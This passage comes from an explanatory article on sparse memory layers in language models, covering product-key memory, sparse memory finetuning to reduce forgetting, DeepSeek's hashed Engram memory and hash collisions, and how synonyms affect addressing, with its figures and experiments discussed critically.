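2. It scores each slot by the dot product kᵢ·q and keeps the k slots with the highest scores.
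3. A softmax turns those k scores into positive weights sᵢ that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the chosen values, y = Σ sᵢvᵢ.
5. It rescales each number in y by an amount that depends on x, and multiplies the result by one more matrix.

Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves. 1,000 first halves and 1,000 second halves give a million combinations. The layer splits the query in the same way and compares each half with only 1,000 half-keys. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so any slot among the best 32 must combine one of the 32 best first halves with one of the 32 best second halves. The layer then checks only those 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations to find the best 32 slots.

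Suppose a layer keeps the two highest-scoring slots for each input, and the scores for Tom Smith's two slots are 3 and 1. The softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. During training, the gradient for each chosen value is its weight times the gradient for y. All other values have a gradient of exactly zero.

This limits the entanglement that Wang and Sun describe. If s and s′ are the slot weights for Tom Smith and Tom Baker, with zeros for the unused slots, a training step on the values changes Tom Smith's y by

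Δy = −η‖s‖² ∂L/∂y − η(s·s′) ∂L/∂y′

This is their formula with slot weights in place of hidden units. If the two men share only one slot, which has a weight of 0.12 for each of them, s·s′ is 0.014 and ‖s‖² is 0.79. An update for Tom Baker then changes Tom Smith's y by less than 2% of what an equal update for Tom Smith would. If they share no slots, the update for Tom Baker doesn't change Tom Smith's y.

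The formula covers only the values. All inputs also share the matrix that produces the query and the layers below it. If training changes those, Tom Smith's query can shift enough to select different slots, and the network can no longer retrieve what it stored about him, even though the stored values are intact.

### A memory layer for names

Sparse memory can give different concepts distinct addresses, reduce forgetting, and improve generalization, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a notebook with a separate page for each person has distinct addresses, and adding a page erases nothing. But writing on Tom Smith's page that Mary Stone is his wife doesn't record on her page that Tom is her husband.

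Wang and Sun tested generalization by measuring how well their models reversed facts. In the models that predict concept vectors, they replaced the last MLP in the recognition module with a memory layer, and chose settings under which the module effectively gives each distinct name its own embedding. This greatly improved reversal, though performance still fell slightly as they added semantic layers.

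The memory layer also did much better than the wider standard module, which had almost as many parameters. The memory layer's 61.4 million effective parameters amount to a separate vector of 768 numbers for each of the 80,000 entities in the data. Storage of this kind grows in proportion to the number of entities. A million entities with vectors of 4,096 numbers would need about 4.1 billion parameters, more than half as many as Llama 2-7B has.

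Changing the recognition module while keeping its size almost constant gives better evidence that overlap matters than comparing shallow and deep models does. But it doesn't show whether the overlap did harm during learning or when the model's answer was scored. Separate vectors prevent updates from mixing during learning, and they also make it easier to tell the correct person from others with similar names during scoring. Wang and Sun could separate the two effects by training with the memory layer's vectors fixed at positions that overlap as much as those in the standard model. Updates to those vectors could then no longer mix, but similar names would still be hard to tell apart.

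The memory layer didn't help models that predicted names token by token. Wang and Sun also tested a model that combined the layer with concept vectors on arithmetic. It was trained on facts such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", and had to work out the value of Z. This requires a reversal, because the model first computes "X plus Y" as 8 and must then attach that value to the name Z. With six semantic layers, the combined model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718, while the token-by-token models failed. Wang and Sun don't report this test for a concept-vector model without a memory layer, so it isn't clear how much the memory contributed.

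### Learning new facts with less forgetting

To study forgetting, Lin and colleagues trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a memory of one million slots replaced the MLP in layer 12 of 22. The layer produces four queries per token, and each query reads 32 slots.

They found that sparse reading isn't enough to prevent forgetting. When they trained every slot that the new facts used, the model still forgot old knowledge, probably because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore updated only slots that the current batch of text used unusually often. To find these, they borrowed a measure from document search called TF-IDF:

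score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, B is the number of background batches of general text (1,000 in the main experiments), and bᵢ is the number of those batches that read slot i at least once.

Suppose one slot accounts for 1% of the batch's reads but also appears in 999 of the 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/1,000), or about 0.00001. Another slot accounts for 0.1% of the reads but appears in a single background batch, so its score is 0.001 × log(1,001/2), or about 0.006. Training updates the second slot but not the first, although the model still reads both when it produces its output.

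In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Each batch contained many paraphrases of one fact, and training updated only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots. Lin and colleagues compared this method, sparse memory finetuning, with full finetuning, which changes all the weights, and with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. To measure forgetting, they tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, and used F1 to score the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. F1 fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory finetuning. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other methods.

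Part of this difference comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues used the best one they found for each method: plain gradient descent for sparse memory, and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the other two. Their appendix gives results for the other methods with plain gradient descent:

| Method | F1 on the new facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
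| Steps too small to change the model's scores | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| LoRA, best result on the new facts | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Full finetuning, smaller steps | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Full finetuning, larger steps | 0.65 | 0.01 |

With this optimizer, LoRA lost about a third of its score on NaturalQuestions instead of 71%. But it learned less than sparse memory finetuning, which scored above 0.7 on the new facts. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. The starting score was only 0.14, so the experiment measures how well each method preserves a small amount of knowledge in a weak model.

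The models also differed before finetuning. Only one had a memory layer, and that one started with better scores. This difference doesn't explain the result, because the memory model forgot far more when Lin and colleagues changed all its weights than when they updated only selected slots. The memory layer made selective updates possible but didn't prevent forgetting by itself.

They also tested the methods on a stream of 1,824 Wikipedia passages, using 100 questions based on them. When trained on rewritten versions of each passage, full finetuning and LoRA matched the sparse method on those questions but again forgot more. The sparse method updated 10,000 slots per batch in this test, because a passage contains more information than a single fact.

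The model forgot significantly more when Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions themselves as the background text, because the scores no longer protected slots that other kinds of text use. A developer therefore needs a reasonable sample of whatever the model should remember.

None of these tests shows whether the method keeps similar entities apart. If two facts each updated a random 500 of the million slots, they would share 0.25 slots on average, but facts about similar people may share many more. One of the trivia facts was that the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban. Lin and colleagues measured how learning such facts affected the model's general knowledge and mathematics, but not how it affected the model's answers about other swimmers or other people named Smith.

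Capacity may also become a problem. A thousand updates of 500 slots each could change up to half the table. The actual fraction is probably lower, since facts can share slots, but a much longer stream would eventually have to reuse slots that hold earlier facts.

### Adding memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues trained their model with a memory layer from the start. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) instead added memory to an existing model with half a billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They replaced the MLPs in three layers with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they first trained the new layers on general conversations to restore its abilities.

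They also tried a second rule for choosing slots, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

score(i) = p(i) log[p(i) / g(i)]

where p(i) is slot i's share of the reads in the current batch and g(i) is its estimated share in background text. Goyal and colleagues estimate g(i) from the same counts that TF-IDF uses. The two rules therefore treat background use alike, and the KL rule gives extra weight to slots that the current batch reads heavily.

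TF-IDF preserved more general knowledge when the model learned trivia facts, while the KL rule was more stable when the model learned from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Full finetuning made the model worse at mathematics in both cases. The fully finetuned model also learned little of the new material in the time allowed, so the finetuning settings may not have been well chosen. Goyal and colleagues show these results only as curves, and they didn't include LoRA.

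The same four researchers added LoRA to the comparison in a follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They trained the same Qwen model on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Sparse memory finetuning raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and kept performance on both measures of forgetting within about 1 point of the original model's. LoRA and full finetuning improved accuracy more but clearly reduced performance on both measures.

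This result is less favourable than that of Lin and colleagues, whose sparse method forgot less without learning less. Any method can reduce forgetting by changing the model less, so a fair comparison has to stop each method at the same accuracy on the new task. Lin and colleagues came close to such a comparison by plotting learning against forgetting for many settings, and the sparse method had the better trade-off. It isn't yet known whether this advantage also holds when developers add memory to an existing model.

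### Engram: looking up word sequences

In a memory layer, the address depends on a query that the network computes. Engram, a DeepSeek module described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), uses the text itself as the address. It is designed to store common phrases and names so that the network doesn't have to reconstruct them from their tokens each time.

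At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens. It can't give every possible sequence its own entry, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs. It therefore uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each sequence into a row number in a smaller table. Different sequences sometimes get the same row, which is called a collision. To limit the interference this causes, Engram looks up each sequence in eight tables with different hash functions and joins the results. If two sequences collide in only one table, they share an eighth of their stored pattern.

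Hashing removes the overlap that comes from shared names. "Tom Smith" and "Adam Smith" end in the same token, but a good hash function sends the two pairs to unrelated rows, so an update to one row leaves the other unchanged. Engram instead has random overlap between sequences that may have nothing in common.

The stored pattern e then passes through a gate, which compares it with the hidden state h:

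α = sigmoid(h·W_K e / √d), output = α W_V e

W_K and W_V are learned matrices, d is the length of the hidden state, and the formula omits the rescaling of both vectors before the comparison. The sigmoid turns the comparison into a number between 0 and 1. If a collision returns a pattern that doesn't fit the context, α should be close to 0 and little of the pattern gets through. But all sequences use the same two matrices, so updates from different sequences can still mix there during training.

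Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token uses only a few. They removed 17 of the 72 experts that tokens can choose from and used the freed parameters for a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. The original model and the one with Engram both had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

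| Test | Experts only | With Engram | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| Facts about entities, many of them obscure (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |

Engram improved scores least on the two tests that come closest to asking about particular entities, where we would expect the largest gains if it helped mainly by keeping entities apart. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that Engram does work the early layers would otherwise have to do. They cite an example in which a language model took six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales", first representing the country, then the title, and finally the person. In their own comparison, the representations at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar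 to those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

The model nevertheless came to rely on Engram for facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off after training, performance on factual questions fell to between 29% and 44% of its original level, while reading comprehension kept 81% to 93%. This drop doesn't show that a network trained without Engram would have confused or forgotten those facts, since the model with experts alone answered nearly as many trivia questions.

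Engram slowed text processing by at most 2.8%, even with a table of 100 billion parameters stored outside the graphics processor. The larger drawback is that memory leaves fewer parameters for the model's experts. Cheng and colleagues got the best results when memory took 20% to 25% of the parameters that a token doesn't use. Beyond that, performance declined because the model had too few experts left for tasks that depend on context. The researchers didn't test whether Engram reduces forgetting when a model learns new facts after training.

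### Does removing collisions help?

If interference between stored sequences were a serious problem for Engram, removing collisions should improve the model. Tao Lin (2026) tested this in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* by comparing two versions of the model, each with exactly 313,567,232 parameters. One used ordinary hashing. The other gave each of the 100,000 most frequent pairs and the 100,000 most frequent triples its own row, and hashed only the rest. These frequent sequences accounted for about 55% of the lookups for pairs and 23% of those for triples.

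| Version | Mean validation loss | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hashing | 4.4809 | 0.0082 |
| No collisions for frequent sequences | 4.4799 | 0.0123 |

The difference of 0.001 is far smaller than the variation between runs with different random seeds. The collision-free version was also 11% to 12% slower, because it has to check whether each sequence is on the list of frequent ones.

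With only three seeds per version, however, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. The standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.025 around the difference. In DeepSeek's comparison, replacing some experts with Engram lowered validation loss by 0.012. The two losses aren't strictly comparable because they come from different models and data, but Lin's experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

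The experiment was also small. Excluding its memory, the network had 185 million parameters. It trained on about 82 million tokens, while DeepSeek's models trained on 262 billion. Lin describes the experiment as a quick test of an idea and warns that the results could differ at larger scales.

*Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) describes a hashed memory in which sequences of different lengths share one table, so a pair can collide with a triple. After training on 32 billion tokens, it did no worse than a version with separate tables. The paper suggests that the gate filters out the collisions, but the comparison doesn't test the gate separately.

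*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) instead recommends avoiding collisions, and reports that they become unusually common when the table size is close to a multiple of the vocabulary size. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens, the table has 30V rows, and the hash function gives the pair (a, b) the row number

(aV + b) mod 30V = (a mod 30)V + b

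All pairs ending in the same token b then have to fit into 30 rows. With thousands of first names, hundreds of people called Smith would share each row. A badly chosen hash function can therefore bring back the overlap between people who share a name, which hashing should remove.

### Do collisions act as a useful constraint?

Lin even suggests that collisions may help by regularizing the network, or keeping it from fitting accidental details of its training data. A row shared by several sequences can't fit the peculiarities of any one of them too closely.

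The evidence for this comes from how the loss changed during training. At first, all versions predicted the next token better after frequent sequences than after rare ones. Later this reversed. In versions with ordinary hashing it reversed at step 3,000, and in the collision-free versions earlier:

| Frequent pairs and triples with their own rows | Step at which the advantage reversed |
|---|---|
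| None | 3,000 |
| 100,000 of each | 2,750 |
| 50,000 of each | 2,250 |
| 20,000 of each | 2,000 |

Lin interprets the earlier reversal as a sign that the network overfits frequent sequences sooner when they don't share rows. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the three collision-free versions, because the one that protected the most sequences from collisions should have reversed first but reversed last. The three versions also use different definitions of "frequent", so each row of the table compares different sets of positions.

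The reversal could occur without overfitting. Many words can follow a common pair such as "of the", whereas a rare sequence may have only one or two likely continuations. A network learns common sequences first, but once it has also learned the rare ones, it may predict the next word better after a rare sequence than after a common one. To detect overfitting, Lin would have to compare the loss on training text with the loss on new text, separately for frequent and rare sequences. Overfitting is also less likely here than in most small experiments, because the network processed fewer tokens than the training set contained.

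The experiment also removed collisions and split the memory into separate tables for frequent and rare sequences at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Lin acknowledges this, calls the evidence correlational, and proposes a control that keeps the split but hashes both tables. For now, the results support the weaker claim that removing collisions for frequent sequences didn't noticeably help a small model. Any regularization from collisions had no measurable effect on the model's overall loss.

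Lin thinks the gate may be a bigger problem than the collisions. In one model, the average loss was 5.28 at positions where α was above 0.8 and 3.90 where it was between 0.2 and 0.4, so the network used its memory most where its predictions were worst. This could be a fault, as Lin argues, or the memory could contribute most at positions that are difficult anyway. Comparing the loss at those positions with and without the memory would distinguish these explanations.

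### When two names mean the same thing

Distinct addresses are useful only if different names refer to different things, which is true of Wang and Sun's invented names but not of synonyms. Separate slots keep facts about Tom Smith from interfering with facts about Tom Baker. But if "Tom Smith" and "Thomas Smith" are the same person and use separate slots, s·s′ is 0 and a fact learned under one name changes nothing under the other.

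How serious this is depends on how the network chooses the address. A memory layer with a learned query can send both names to the same slots if the layers below have learned to represent them similarly. A hash function can't learn to do this, and it also gives two people called Tom Smith the same row whatever the context. Engram's gate can reduce the effect of that row but can't replace it with the right one.

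Engram handles the simplest synonyms with a rule that merges tokens differing only in capitalization, spacing or accents before hashing. This reduces the number of distinct tokens by 23%, but doesn't connect "Tom" with "Thomas". In a smaller model, removing this step was among the three changes that increased the loss most. Some sharing of addresses therefore helps, even though the rule must also merge some words with different meanings, such as "Apple" the company and "apple" the fruit.

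Different wordings of a fact also cause difficulty in sparse memory finetuning, because the model can use a new fact only if a later question reads some of the slots that training changed. Lin and colleagues found that different paraphrases of a fact read different slots, though all the paraphrases and the question typically shared 100 to 500. For a fact about Vienna, the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, they shared 169 slots, and updating 25 was enough for a correct answer.

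A fact in this kind of memory therefore depends on overlap between different ways of expressing it, rather than on a single entry, and a much sparser memory might lose that overlap. Lin and colleagues reduced the risk by training on a batch of paraphrases for every fact. Producing those paraphrases is part of the extra work that sparse memory requires.
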